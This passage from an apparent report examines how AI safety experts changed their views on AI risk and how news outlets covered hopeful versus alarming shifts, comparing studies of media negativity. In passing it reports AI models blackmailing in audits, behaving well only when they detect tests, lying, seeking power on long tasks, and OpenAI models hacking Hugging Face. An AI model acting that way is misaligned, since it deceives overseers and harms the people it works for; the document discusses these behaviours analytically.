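By this measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, behaved much better than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 had in May, and Opus 4.5 was better still in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had merely tuned its models to its own test.

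Anthropic's researchers used surprisingly simple methods to stop blackmail and similar behaviour. They made examples of good conduct for the model to imitate, extra reinforcement learning tasks and synthetic data for training the reward model. Jon Kutasov did most of the work. From Sonnet 4.5 onward, the rate of this behaviour in Anthropic's tests was essentially zero.

Leike concludes that little of the improvement in Anthropic's models comes from their recognizing tests and behaving well during them. His team found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and removed it. If the model had been behaving well only because it suspected a test, it should have behaved worse once it was less suspicious, but it behaved better. Leike doesn't claim to know whether the same is true of other developers' models.

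Another problem, harder to dismiss, is that Anthropic uses the audits to decide what to fix. When a developer works to raise a score, the score usually rises faster than the thing it measures. Leike calls the method very imperfect, though he adds that other tests and users' impressions agree with its results. He also works for Anthropic, whose models did well. He criticized his previous employer in public, but only once he was leaving.

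In a footnote to his essay, Leike warns that if small interventions can steer a model toward good behaviour, they can also steer it toward bad behaviour. He thinks it would be pretty easy to make an evil version of Claude with the same abilities. His evidence therefore concerns whether developers can get the behaviour they want, and anyone who mostly fears what people will do with AI has less reason to be reassured by it.

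### When models outgrow the people checking them

Leike himself gives the main reason for caution, saying researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. Nearly every current method relies on this, including the ones that fixed the blackmail.

Hubinger's argument starts from the same point. A maths teacher can correct a pupil because she knows which answers are wrong. If the pupil becomes a far better mathematician than she is, she can still mark his homework, but she will reward whatever looks right to her. Similarly, once models do things that no human can evaluate, developers may reward convincing mistakes or lies in training and have no independent way of finding out.

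Hubinger considers current models pretty well aligned and doesn't dispute the evidence about them. He has also become more hopeful about one danger, that pretraining alone would produce a model with bad goals of its own, and has lowered his estimate of its probability from 5–10% to 1–5%. But most of his worry was always about later stages. He expects more capable models to be better at hiding bad intentions, and he expects developers to train models on long tasks such as running a business, where acquiring money and influence is part of doing well. So he could agree with all of Leike's charts and still give the estimate above 10% that made headlines in September 2026.

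Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for using weaker AI to oversee stronger AI had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into them than he hoped. He too thinks that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability. Someone could add him to the list of hopeful researchers by quoting his remark about the methods working better than expected and leaving out his doubts about more advanced models.

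It isn't clear whether the hard part has begun. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), a blog post from an AI safety researcher, argues that models have probably already passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe, and that alignment has kept improving anyway. Models show little sign of scheming or colluding, so developers can use them to monitor one another. The post calls this perhaps the most important good news so far. The claim about supervision seems to contradict Leike and Hubinger, who think people can still understand what models do, but models may produce too much for people to read long before they produce anything too clever for people to follow. If so, developers have coped with the amount of output but not yet with output people can't understand, which is what Hubinger worries about.

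The same post is gloomier overall than its good news suggests. It says that more capable models are better aligned, but that the stakes are rising faster than alignment is improving and society isn't preparing. It also rejects the idea that AI can take over alignment research from here.

Leike is much keener on that idea. He argues that humans only have to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than work out for themselves how to control a superintelligence. He thinks such a model is close. By the end of 2025, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, and in an informal poll, alignment managers at Anthropic said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

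The plan postpones the hardest problem, since people can check the work of a human-level researcher in their own field. But a lot of research involves what Leike calls fuzzy tasks, which have no clear right answer, such as deciding which idea is worth pursuing. His team spent much of 2025 trying to get models to do these reliably and made little progress. He hopes to get around this by letting models try many ideas and keeping the ones that work.

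A reader of the essay raised a good objection. Human science corrects itself because different people make different mistakes and criticize one another. If copies of one model do most of the research and other copies check it, they may all miss the same thing. The same objection applies to automated auditing, where AI models do both the probing and the judging.

A researcher can think the technical problems are solvable and still doubt that companies will solve them. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Greenblatt has written that misalignment risk could fall to 7% with serious international coordination and investment. On this view, a researcher can become more hopeful about alignment and stay just as worried about catastrophe, because the risk of catastrophe depends on what people do as well as on what the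 models are like.

### Who had really been more worried

It is easy to list more optimists, but many of them may never have changed their minds. Rohin Shah, who leads safety work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, gave Wiblin a hopeful interview in December 2025. He argued that researchers can already work on overseeing more capable systems and will probably see problems coming. That argument doesn't show that he used to think otherwise, so it isn't evidence of a change of mind, and neither are the repeated warnings that put lifelong worriers in the news. *Have we already lost?* (2026) says that improvised, experimental alignment methods went further than "some expected", but doesn't say who was surprised.

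The earlier optimistic essays, from 2023, have the same problem. Quintin Pope answered one of the best-known pessimists point by point in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. He and Nora Belrose then argued that AI is easy to control and put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. These essays are worth reading for their arguments against other people's fears, but they don't establish that Pope or Belrose had shared those fears, so both should count as "unknown".

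Alex Turner's change of mind deserves more weight, because he had helped build one of the arguments for worry and then found a flaw in how people applied it. He became known for a mathematical result that, for most goals, the best strategy in many situations involves gaining power, and people cited it as a reason to fear advanced AI. He later distanced himself from that use of the result because it describes perfect optimizers, which real training doesn't seem to produce. As with Noah Smith, who changed his mind in the opposite direction, a reader can see which step of the argument Turner came to reject.

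A less famous change of mind, by a writer on the forum LessWrong, was too gradual for any journalist to report. By early 2026 the writer's p(doom) had come down over about five years, mainly because of how language models turned out. Around then, the writer tried to estimate how hard alignment is by comparing it with earlier engineering problems. With a lot of help from AI models, the writer put the work behind steam-engine safety at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years and the Apollo moon landings at about 3.5 million. Alignment had received something like 10,000 so far, and its difficulty seemed to lie between the two.

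In the post, the writer guesses that the work is only 10–20% done and probably won't be finished in time. A reader who saw only that conclusion would think the writer was growing more afraid.

### Where the cases appeared and what came after

Most of these changes of mind appeared in places that few people outside the field visit. Garriga-Alonso and Leike wrote on their own blogs. Dalrymple explained his in an almost two-and-a-half-hour podcast episode and two forum dialogues, one of which moves quickly from AI to simulated universes. The outlet that covered all three together was Transformer, a specialist newsletter.

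Dalrymple also appeared on a podcast for a more general audience, in the Center for Humane Technology episode *Have we trained AI to lie to itself?* According to its introduction, the episode will explain how his research changed the way he thinks about AI, but the introduction leads with the models' "quirky, confusing, and sometimes concerning behaviors". Someone who saw only the title would be unlikely to guess that the guest was one of the field's most dramatic converts to optimism.

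Two of the three resigned, which should have attracted news coverage because each departure had a date and a public explanation. Garriga-Alonso quit in December 2025, and Dalrymple announced on 1 April 2026 that he was leaving the UK agency, though his programme continued. But neither man is widely known. Yoshua Bengio, who also became more optimistic in 2026, is far better known, and fame may affect coverage as much as the direction of the change does.

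The dates of these hopeful statements complicate any count of them, because all came before the public knew that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, the incident that alarmed Coxon. Leike's essay came out six months before the attack, and Dalrymple's podcast appeared on 12 July 2026, in the same week as the attack. The statements therefore don't show how the researchers reacted to it.

The attack might not have changed their minds, and an optimist could reasonably have moved in either direction. Garriga-Alonso had argued that developers can survive failures and learn from them, and the world did survive this one. But Leike's audits had shown OpenAI's models improving well before the attack, which suggests that good scores in a test conversation don't guarantee good behaviour from agents working on their own for days.

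One small sign of second thoughts is an edit Garriga-Alonso made to the forum version of his essay. He had defended insider trading in a footnote, and he later called that view naive, adding that perhaps the rest of the post was naive too. The edit could be a real retreat or self-mockery, and it doesn't mention any incident.

It is safest to record the three men's views with dates, so that Leike is listed as hopeful as of January 2026 and Dalrymple as of July. Without the dates, a tally made that autumn would compare worried people who had seen the summer's incidents with hopeful people who had spoken before those incidents. It would also miss any optimist who had since become nervous again, a change that is easy to miss if he tells only his colleagues, as Leike did in 2025.

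## The same experts moving in both directions: how the coverage compared

News of Jacob Coxon's fear reached far more people than news of David Dalrymple's hope, but the two men and their announcements differ in too many ways for that to show what news outlets prefer. Comparing two changes of mind by the same person is fairer. A well-known scientist who becomes frightened and later calmer is roughly as famous both times, so fame can't explain why one change got more coverage.

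Even when the expert is the same, the two changes of mind still differ in other ways, such as how each was made public. Suppose outlets have no preference between hopeful and alarming news but report resignations four times as often as essays (an invented figure). An expert who resigns in alarm and later writes a hopeful essay will then get four times as much coverage for the alarm, which will look like a preference for bad news.

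Three well-known people have made public statements in both directions. They are Yoshua Bengio, Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike.

### Bengio's fear and Bengio's fix

Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal who shared the Turing Award, computer science's closest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun. He had known the arguments about losing control of AI for more than a decade. In an April 2026 interview with Wiblin, he said he used to be "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was so far off that people would enjoy AI's benefits long before then.

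Bengio couldn't keep up his earlier attitude after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) describes it as motivated reasoning, since he wanted to go on with work he loved. He told Wiblin that love for his children finally overcame it. The shift was partly emotional, as with Coxon, but his estimate also changed, because a danger he had thought distant now looked close.

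*AI 'godfather' Yoshua Bengio says he's found a fix for AI's biggest risks* (Goldman, 2026), a Fortune interview from January 2026, reports that Bengio's optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. He became more hopeful because he thinks he knows how to build a different kind of AI, a reason quite unlike Leike's or Dalrymple's. The behavior of today's models doesn't reassure him, and he thinks they lie and can often tell when someone is testing them.

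Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, calls the design Scientist AI. A model that learns by imitating people may pick up their goals, and training a model to please people may teach it to deceive them. A Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate how likely statements are to be true. According to LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the design's two main features are that training teaches the model to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true" and never rewards it for the effects of its answers, so it should gain nothing by manipulating anyone. Developers could first use it as a guard that estimates whether another AI's planned action would do harm. Bengio has since extended the idea to systems that act, by asking the predictor which action would probably achieve a user's goal safely.

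Fortune's headline made this sound more finished than it was. In January Bengio said it could be done "in a reasonable number of years", and LawZero didn't publish the mathematics until July. By April LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, while a full-scale model would cost billions. Wiblin notes in his introduction to the interview that critics worry it will arrive too late to matter.

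Bengio's hope also covers only the risk of losing control of AI. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to seize power is now probably the more likely catastrophe, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. He gave no overall probability, so we don't know how far his p(doom) fell. He still says that even a 1% chance of everyone dying is unacceptable.

One news index query about his January statement returned ten results. Two retold the Fortune interview, Infobae's *Uno de los 'padrinos de la IA' afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) in Spanish and HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume* in Romanian. None of the ten came from an outlet other than Fortune that had done its own reporting. There is no matching count for 2023, so we can't say which of his two shifts got more coverage.

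But Fortune's hopeful interview can be compared with its own earlier coverage. Three and a half months before, it had published Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, which drew on remarks Bengio made to the Wall Street Journal. By his own later account, he was already growing more hopeful then, as he dates most of the mathematical work behind his optimism to roughly August 2025 onward. Neither article misrepresents him much. He thinks that the danger is serious and that a solution exists, so the headline depends largely on which of the two a reporter asks about.

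In autumn 2026, news outlets mostly asked about the danger. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) was based on an interview he gave to the news agency AFP. In the fullest quotation on losing control, Bengio was explaining why companies say "we're losing control", though he evidently agrees with them. He also said people like him had expected this for a long time, which suggests he hadn't just changed his mind. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers"* (2026) followed in November. Its description says Bengio helped create generative AI and "now he worries" society isn't ready, although he had been worrying for more than three years.

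A reader who first heard of Bengio that autumn would probably think he had recently come to fear AI, although his most recent documented change of mind had made him more hopeful.

### Kokotajlo's moving dates

Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development in 2027 and, in one ending, kills everyone by the mid-2030s to make room for solar panels and data centres. The scenario became famous enough for JD Vance, the US vice president, to allude to it.

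Kokotajlo has changed his forecast many times. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists his medians, the dates by which he thought there was a 50% chance of AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, about 2030 by November 2020, and 2027 by the end of 2022. It then moved later, to 2028 in February 2025 and the end of 2029 in August. By January 2026 it was December 2030.

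These are all changes in timing. The largest by far, a move of about forty years toward concern, happened before *AI 2027* made him well known.

The group's forecasts moved gradually later over most of 2025, but newspapers didn't notice until the end of the year. On 31 December the group published a new forecasting model, which gave newspapers a dated event to report. In January the Guardian, the Independent, the Daily Mirror, the Washington Post and the business magazine Inc. all wrote about the delay, although Kokotajlo's median had moved by only months since November.

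The Guardian's version spread most widely. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) and Antena 3 retold it in Romanian, and it also appeared on tportal and in Večernji list in Croatia and on Dnes.bg in Bulgaria. By 6 January the Hungarian site Qubit had published its own account, *Nem fejlődik elég gyorsan az AI, halasztani kell a világvégét* (2026), whose title means "AI isn't developing fast enough, the end of the world must be postponed".

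So a shift toward optimism was news in at least six countries, but not every headline made the direction clear. The Guardian's did, with "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". So did the Washington Post's, "The world has a few more years", which is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* (2026), an archived copy of the group's post. Inc. said only that he was changing his timeline. The Daily Mirror went with "AI expert reveals exactly how long is left until terrifying end of humanity", and the Independent had an expert warning of a "doom timeline". A reader keeping a mental tally from headlines would probably have counted those last two as alarms.

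The AI Futures Project had a different complaint, that the articles exaggerated the delay. The group had considered 2027 the most likely single year, which isn't the same as the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and spreads the rest thinly over later years. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is the end of 2029. A reporter who compares her most likely year with the median of her next forecast will find a delay of over two years, even if she hasn't changed her mind.

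The group's website made things worse, because its default results used the assumptions of Eli Lifland, a colleague who expects slower progress. The HotNews.ro article accordingly says that the forecast for autonomous coding had slipped from 2027 to the early 2030s, although Kokotajlo's own median was late 2029.

Three months later he reversed direction. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and brought his date for expert-level AI forward by about a year and a half. Recent models were completing longer programming tasks, and he now thought the length of task they could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. In August the AI Futures Project shortened its timelines again, but only slightly.

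The November update was a bigger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this sooner than anyone else in the group, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

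The main reason was METR's report on Anthropic. METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. The group calculated that this was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. But the evidence is weak, because METR also got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and the 80% is only a guess.

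The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought many of the people who changed their dates in November should have updated earlier, since the companies had been describing their pace for some time. He also worried that some were now overreacting. If he is right that many updated late, part of November's shift belongs to earlier months, much as the delay that made news in January belonged mostly to 2025.

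The Chinese news site 凤凰网 ran a full article on Kokotajlo's update, *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), whose headline means "former OpenAI researcher changes his tune". Mother Jones opened its article on the new mood with his remark that he was "scared, sad, and angry". Croxton's Defense One article, *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026), attributes the new dates to "experts" in its headline, so it isn't clear that it should count as coverage of Kokotajlo. On 27 November, he defended his forecast against a more sceptical researcher on a podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). This was the same shift, so a tally should count it only once.

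### Leike, and why Hinton doesn't make a fourth pair

Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 and his hopeful essay of January 2026 are the least useful pair for comparing coverage, although they look ideal. In his resignation post, he complained about OpenAI. His real shift toward concern came in 2025, in an internal memo that no outlet could have reported.

The two announcements also differ in many ways besides direction. One was a public break with the most famous company in AI, and the other was an essay on his own blog. The post has a view count and the essay has a like count, so we can't use them to compare reach. The essay's title, *Alignment is not solved*, also hides the shift, because he put the hopeful part in the subtitle, "But it increasingly looks solvable". Transformer then covered his change of mind under the headline "No, alignment isn't solved".

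Hinton's more hopeful remarks of August 2025 would add a fourth pair if they replaced a gloomier view, but there is no good evidence that they did. His published probabilities cover different periods and don't form a consistent series. When MIT Technology Review interviewed him for an article on how worried experts felt after a disappointing few months for AI, it called him the laureate "who's not sure what's coming". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reprints the opening of his answer, where the biggest recent change he mentions is in other people's views, since people who are hard to dismiss now call AI dangerous. It is safest to record his August remarks as "unknown", and there is no count of how outlets reported them.

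The same article contains a shift toward optimism that is easy to overlook. Its author interviewed 20 people who work on AI safety and governance, and most said their timelines to dangerous systems had grown slightly longer over the past year. One of them, the researcher Jeffrey Ladish, said, "Thank God we have more time." There may have been a dozen or more of these small shifts, but the article reported them together in one sentence, under a headline about people who hadn't been put off.

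### Alarm or reversal?

The table gives the coverage found for each announcement. "Not counted" means that the coverage could have been huge or nonexistent.

| Announcement | Date | Venue | Outlets found | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, toward concern | 2023 | Several public statements | Not counted | – |
| Bengio, toward optimism | 15 January 2026 | Interview in Fortune | 1, plus 2 retellings | "found a fix for AI's biggest risks" (Fortune) |
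| Leike, complaint on resigning | May 2024 | Post on X | Not counted | – |
| Leike, toward optimism | January 2026 | His own blog | Not counted, but at least 1 | "No, alignment isn't solved" (Transformer) |
| Kokotajlo, later dates | 31 December 2025 | Group's blog | 5, plus 6 foreign-language versions | "delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity" (Guardian) |
| Kokotajlo, earlier dates | 2 April 2026 | Group's blog | Not counted | – |
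| Kokotajlo, earlier dates | 10 November 2026 | Group's blog | 2 | "former OpenAI researcher changes his tune" (凤凰网, translated) |

Kokotajlo's five and two shouldn't be turned into a ratio. The five come from the group's own list of articles with mistakes, which leaves out any outlet that got the story right. The two come from searches aimed at November. Those searches also happened to turn up foreign-language versions of January's story, so a search aimed at January would probably find more.

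A preference for alarm among outlets may explain some of this coverage, but not all of it. If it explained everything, Kokotajlo's later dates should have passed almost unnoticed, but four newspapers and a magazine covered them. A major business magazine ran a long interview with Bengio about his hope, whereas Fortune's extinction article about him mostly summarised another paper's interview.

The other explanation, that outlets like a famous person's reversal in either direction, fits better. HotNews.ro's headline on the later dates was that the expert had changed his mind, and the Chinese headline on the earlier dates was much the same. It would also explain why the press exaggerated both of the hopeful shifts, since a bigger reversal makes a better story. Outlets credited Bengio with a fix he hadn't yet built and reported a longer delay than Kokotajlo's own.

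Even so, alarming statements seem to have one advantage in coverage. Bengio's warnings made headlines in October 2025, September 2026 and November 2026 without any new change of mind. Calm statements can also make news without one, as Sara Hooker's did, but Bengio's hopeful headline came when he had a change to announce. His one reported shift toward optimism therefore appears among repeated warnings, and readers who count headlines will be misled even if outlets report actual shifts fairly.

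The timing also differed. In January 2026 people were talking about an AI bubble, and a famous pessimist moving his predicted dates later fitted that mood. METR's November report came out while the midterm elections dominated the news, and after two months of warnings, another frightened expert may not have seemed very new.

Publicity work makes Bengio's case harder to interpret. LawZero announced its new board, which includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, on the day the Fortune interview appeared. An essay by a researcher without a press office might have gone unreported. But Bengio gave AFP his September warning the day before Canada and Germany announced CAN$300 million for LawZero, so the organisation's publicity may have helped both messages get coverage.

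The most serious problem is that these pairs are found through news coverage. If ten famous experts each become frightened and later become calmer, outlets might report all ten shifts toward concern but only three of the shifts toward optimism. Anyone who then looks for experts known to have moved both ways will find only those three, and their coverage will look balanced. The other seven will appear to have stayed worried.

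## What studies of news content show about selection

Anyone who finds cases through the news will miss the people who got no coverage. Researchers can avoid this by starting from a list made for another purpose and checking who or what on it was covered. They have done this for unemployment figures, climate scientists and medical findings. Most research on AI coverage starts from published articles instead, to assess whether they are alarmist or flattering.

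### Alarmist or flattering?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who studies what she calls the AI panic, thinks the press has amplified warnings of extinction. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she cites an analysis of British headlines from early 2023, in which only 13% were about positive uses of AI. She also cites a Guardian journalist who said that an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. She adds that an essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the Financial Times website the day it came out.

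The figure for headlines is the better evidence, because it measures what outlets printed. But if 13% of headlines were positive, the other 87% were not necessarily about extinction, since a headline can be neutral or warn about something much smaller. The readership figures come from single articles, and the Guardian journalist later deleted his tweet. They also reflect readers' choices more than editors', since the Guardian published the best-case article too.

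Ryan Heath, then at Axios, gave Weiss-Blatt a reason other than clicks for preferring bad news. He said there is "no accountability in congratulating a company for achieving great AI". A reporter who thinks this way might ignore a researcher who has become less worried about AI, even if the reporter has no wish to frighten people.

Weiss-Blatt's main complaint is that journalists quote warnings without mentioning that many come from two overlapping movements, rationalism and effective altruism, which share major donors. This is a good reason not to treat every warning as independent. The same caution applies to optimistic views, since some of the researchers who became more optimistic argued their case on the same forums.

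Nielsen reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which he wrote as director of the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. In 2018 a team there led by J. Scott Brennen found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI were tied to the industry's products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Researchers in Canada found that outlets covered AI more as business than as science and quoted very few critics.

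Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors reviewed 30 published studies, and according to Nielsen, most of these found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". *Factsheet 7 Media Coverage*, from the German research institute CAIS, also describes the overall tone of coverage as optimistic. It cites research from 2017 to 2022, so it probably summarizes many of the same studies and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

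*More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues) examined 818 images that six German print outlets used to illustrate articles on AI in 2019 and 2022–23. The images mostly showed people, so even the complaint about killer robots in AI coverage may be exaggerated.

The two sides are partly describing different years, and neither describes the autumn of 2026. Nielsen acknowledges that most of his evidence predates the boom in generative AI. He also mentions early research on British headlines from after the boom began, which found them swinging between great promise and "imminent and systemic dangers". He thinks this coverage is closer to what worries Weiss-Blatt. That research may also be the source of her 13% figure. She wrote in 2025 that the mood had moved from threat to opportunity over the previous year.

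### What tone can't tell us

Even if they agreed about the tone, that wouldn't tell us how outlets choose among experts who changed their minds. Suppose outlets publish 1,000 articles about AI in a month, and 800 of them are cheerful reports on products and share prices. Ten articles report that an expert has changed their mind, and in nine of them the expert has become more worried. Nielsen's claim that the coverage is mostly favorable and Weiss-Blatt's claim that readers hear far more from the frightened would then both be true.

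Neither of them could say whether nine to one was unfair. If 90 experts had become more worried that month and 10 had become calmer, the press treated both groups alike. If 50 had moved each way, the publicity ratio (the publicity rate for worried experts divided by the rate for calm ones) was 9.

The press can also favor the AI industry and quote its executives often while rarely reporting that a safety researcher has become more optimistic. An executive quoted in a story about a new chatbot is promoting a product, and she probably thought well of AI last year too, so her quote probably doesn't reflect a change of mind.

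Some newer studies look at who gets quoted or named, which is closer to this report's question. Koushik and Zenil (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Estimating Bias, Favouritism and Distortion in Scientific Journalism*, counted how often Wired, New Scientist and Quanta mentioned living scientists between 2014 and 2024. More than 5,200 scientists had fewer than ten mentions each, while a few had more than 50. Koushik and Zenil conclude that these magazines build their coverage around personalities and that this distorts science.

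I don't think their numbers can carry that conclusion.

The study has no list of the scientists the magazines passed over, so the famous few can't be compared with them. Its measure of inequality is also surprisingly low, at 0.18 for Quanta and 0.08 for the other two, on a scale from 0 (everyone gets equal attention) to 1 (one person gets all of it). Steven Strogatz, who tops Quanta's list, hosts a podcast for the magazine, which would explain many of his mentions.

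*Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) compares manual and automated ways of coding who speaks in the AI debate and how they present the subject. Work like this could show how often the media quote worried and calm experts. But content analysis covers only published text, so it can't include experts whom nobody quoted.

### Bad news about unemployment

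Economic news is easier to study because governments publish the unemployment rate whether it is good or bad. Soroka (2012), in *The Gatekeeping Function*, used such figures to compare the distribution of what happened in the economy with the distribution of what appeared in the media. The gatekeeping function is whatever turns the first into the second. He studied unemployment first, then inflation and interest rates.

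The idea is easiest to see as a ratio:

weight of an event = its share of coverage ÷ its share of real events

In an invented example, small falls in unemployment occur in 40% of months but get only 20% of the coverage, while large rises occur in 5% of months and get 15% of the coverage. Dividing the share of coverage by the share of months gives weights of 0.5 for small falls and 3 for large rises, so a month with a large rise gets six times as much coverage as a month with a small fall. This calculation requires the real shares, which nobody has for experts' changes of mind.

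In his later book, *Negativity in Democratic Politics* (2014), Soroka noted that almost everyone agreed the media lean negative, but that few people had measured by how much. According to the Center for Political Studies, where he was a researcher, the book found strong evidence that negative information predominates in political news. Soroka and Wlezien's *Negativity and Misinformation* (2026) analyzed more than 20 years of transcripts from six American broadcasters and found that inaccurate coverage of unemployment was associated with giving too much weight to bad news.

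A good objection to this kind of research is that bad news may simply be more surprising. Armona, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What is Newsworthy?*, using the evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC from 1968 to 2013. On days when the government announced the unemployment rate, a broadcast was 5.4 percentage points more likely to report on unemployment if the rate had risen. They measured surprise as how far the actual rate was from their estimate of what a well-informed viewer would have expected that month. After they accounted for surprise, the difference shrank to 2.4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

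The simple comparison was misleading for two reasons. It compared months when unemployment rose with months when it either fell or stayed the same, and months without a change make little news. Unemployment also tends to rise by larger amounts than it falls, so the rises were bigger news. The same correction removed an apparent preference for reporting American casualties in Iraq over those in Afghanistan. The numbers from Iraq were harder to predict, and accounting for this took the gap from 10 points to about −1.

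Armona and colleagues caution that this doesn't make the news unbiased. They counted whether a broadcast mentioned unemployment, so one positive sentence counted as much as a long negative report. Their result is compatible with Soroka's view that the content leans negative. A remaining gap of 2.4 points might also be real but too small for their data to confirm.

*A Model of Attentiveness to Outlying News* (Lamberson and Soroka, 2024) argues that negative news does well because it is usually further from what people expect, and that the preference for it shifts as expectations change. Whether outlets prefer bad news or surprising news doesn't matter much to a reader trying to work out which way experts' views are moving. If she hears from worried experts more often, her count is off by the same amount whichever preference is the cause. The distinction matters more for predicting how coverage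 will change.

Surprise alone can't explain what gets covered, though. On 18 February 2020 the Oxford Mail reported that Sarah Gilbert's team at Oxford might be able to develop a coronavirus vaccine quickly. This good news was both very surprising and very important. But Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook found that Fox News, CNN, the New York Times and the Washington Post didn't begin covering her work on the virus until late April, and then emphasized officials and experts who played down her timeline. This is a single case, and the caution was reasonable at the time. Still, one might expect newspapers to treat a safety researcher who says that alignment is going well in the same way.

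### Climate scientists and contrarians

The climate study is closer to the question about AI because it counts people. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, listed 386 prominent contrarians, people who publicly reject mainstream findings on climate change. They drew the names from speakers at the Heartland Institute's conferences, a contrarian report's lead authors and the profiles on DeSmog, a website that tracks climate disinformation. They compared these people with the 386 most-cited scientists from about 200,000 research papers, searching roughly 100,000 articles published up to 2016 for all 772 names.

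According to the summary, contrarians appeared in 49% more articles, but the gap depends heavily on which people and outlets one counts.

| People in each group | Outlets | Articles with contrarians | Articles with scientists | Who appeared more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | All | 26,072 | 17,530 | Contrarians, by 49% |
| 386 | 30 mainstream | 2,482 | 2,463 | Contrarians, by 1% |
| 224 published researchers | All | 16,670 | 15,896 | Contrarians, by 5% |
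| 224 published researchers | 30 mainstream | 1,619 | 2,235 | Scientists, by 38% |

Petersen and colleagues give the third difference as 1%, but it is 5% by their own counts. Only 224 of the contrarians had published any research in the database, and the last two rows compare those 224 with the 224 most-cited scientists. Most of the contrarians' advantage therefore came from politicians, business people and other non-scientists who appeared in smaller outlets and on blogs.

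The researchers made the two groups the same size, so the second row doesn't show that the mainstream press was fair. Petersen and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2–3% of researchers were unconvinced that humans are changing the climate. Suppose a field has 97 convinced scientists and 3 unconvinced ones, and the two sides get equal coverage of 50 articles each. Each unconvinced scientist then gets about 17 articles and each convinced one about half an article, so the unconvinced scientists get publicity at about 32 times the rate of the convinced ones.

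People also got onto the two lists in different ways, contrarians largely by speaking in public and scientists by writing papers that other scientists cited. Half of the scientists appeared in five articles or fewer, while the typical contrarian appeared in about 22. This comparison exaggerates how visible contrarians are in general, because a contrarian who never gave a speech or signed a report would probably not be on the list at all. Comparing the AI researchers who resigned in alarm with a random sample of calm ones would exaggerate the visibility of alarmed researchers in the same way.

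Being named in an article also isn't the same as being endorsed by it. Petersen and colleagues read 2,256 articles from six major American and British outlets more closely and found that most people were merely mentioned. An article that names a contrarian to correct him still adds to his total number of appearances.

The usual explanation for equal coverage is that journalists like to quote both sides. In AI, this habit could overrepresent experts who have become more optimistic. If shifts toward optimism are rarer than shifts toward worry, an editor who wants one worried expert and one calm expert gives each calm expert better odds of being chosen. The publicity ratio would then be below 1, and readers would underestimate how many experts had become more worried.

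### First findings and later refutations

Meta-analyses provide a particularly good list of medical studies to check against news coverage, because they pool all the studies on a question that researchers can find, including the dull ones that no newspaper covered. In *Poor replication validity of biomedical association studies reported by newspapers* (2017), Estelle Dumas-Mallet and colleagues took 4,723 studies linking risk factors to diseases from meta-analyses and searched a newspaper archive for coverage of each. Newspapers had covered 156 of them.

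Newspapers covered 13% of the first studies on a question and 1.2% of the later ones when the risk factor was something like a gene. For lifestyle factors such as smoking, they covered 13% of first studies and 10% of later ones. They also preferred studies from prestigious journals, which may explain part of the difference.

First findings are often wrong, and newspapers seldom report it. Newspapers ran 234 articles on 35 initial studies that later meta-analyses did not confirm. Only four articles reported a later negative result and mentioned that it contradicted the earlier claim.

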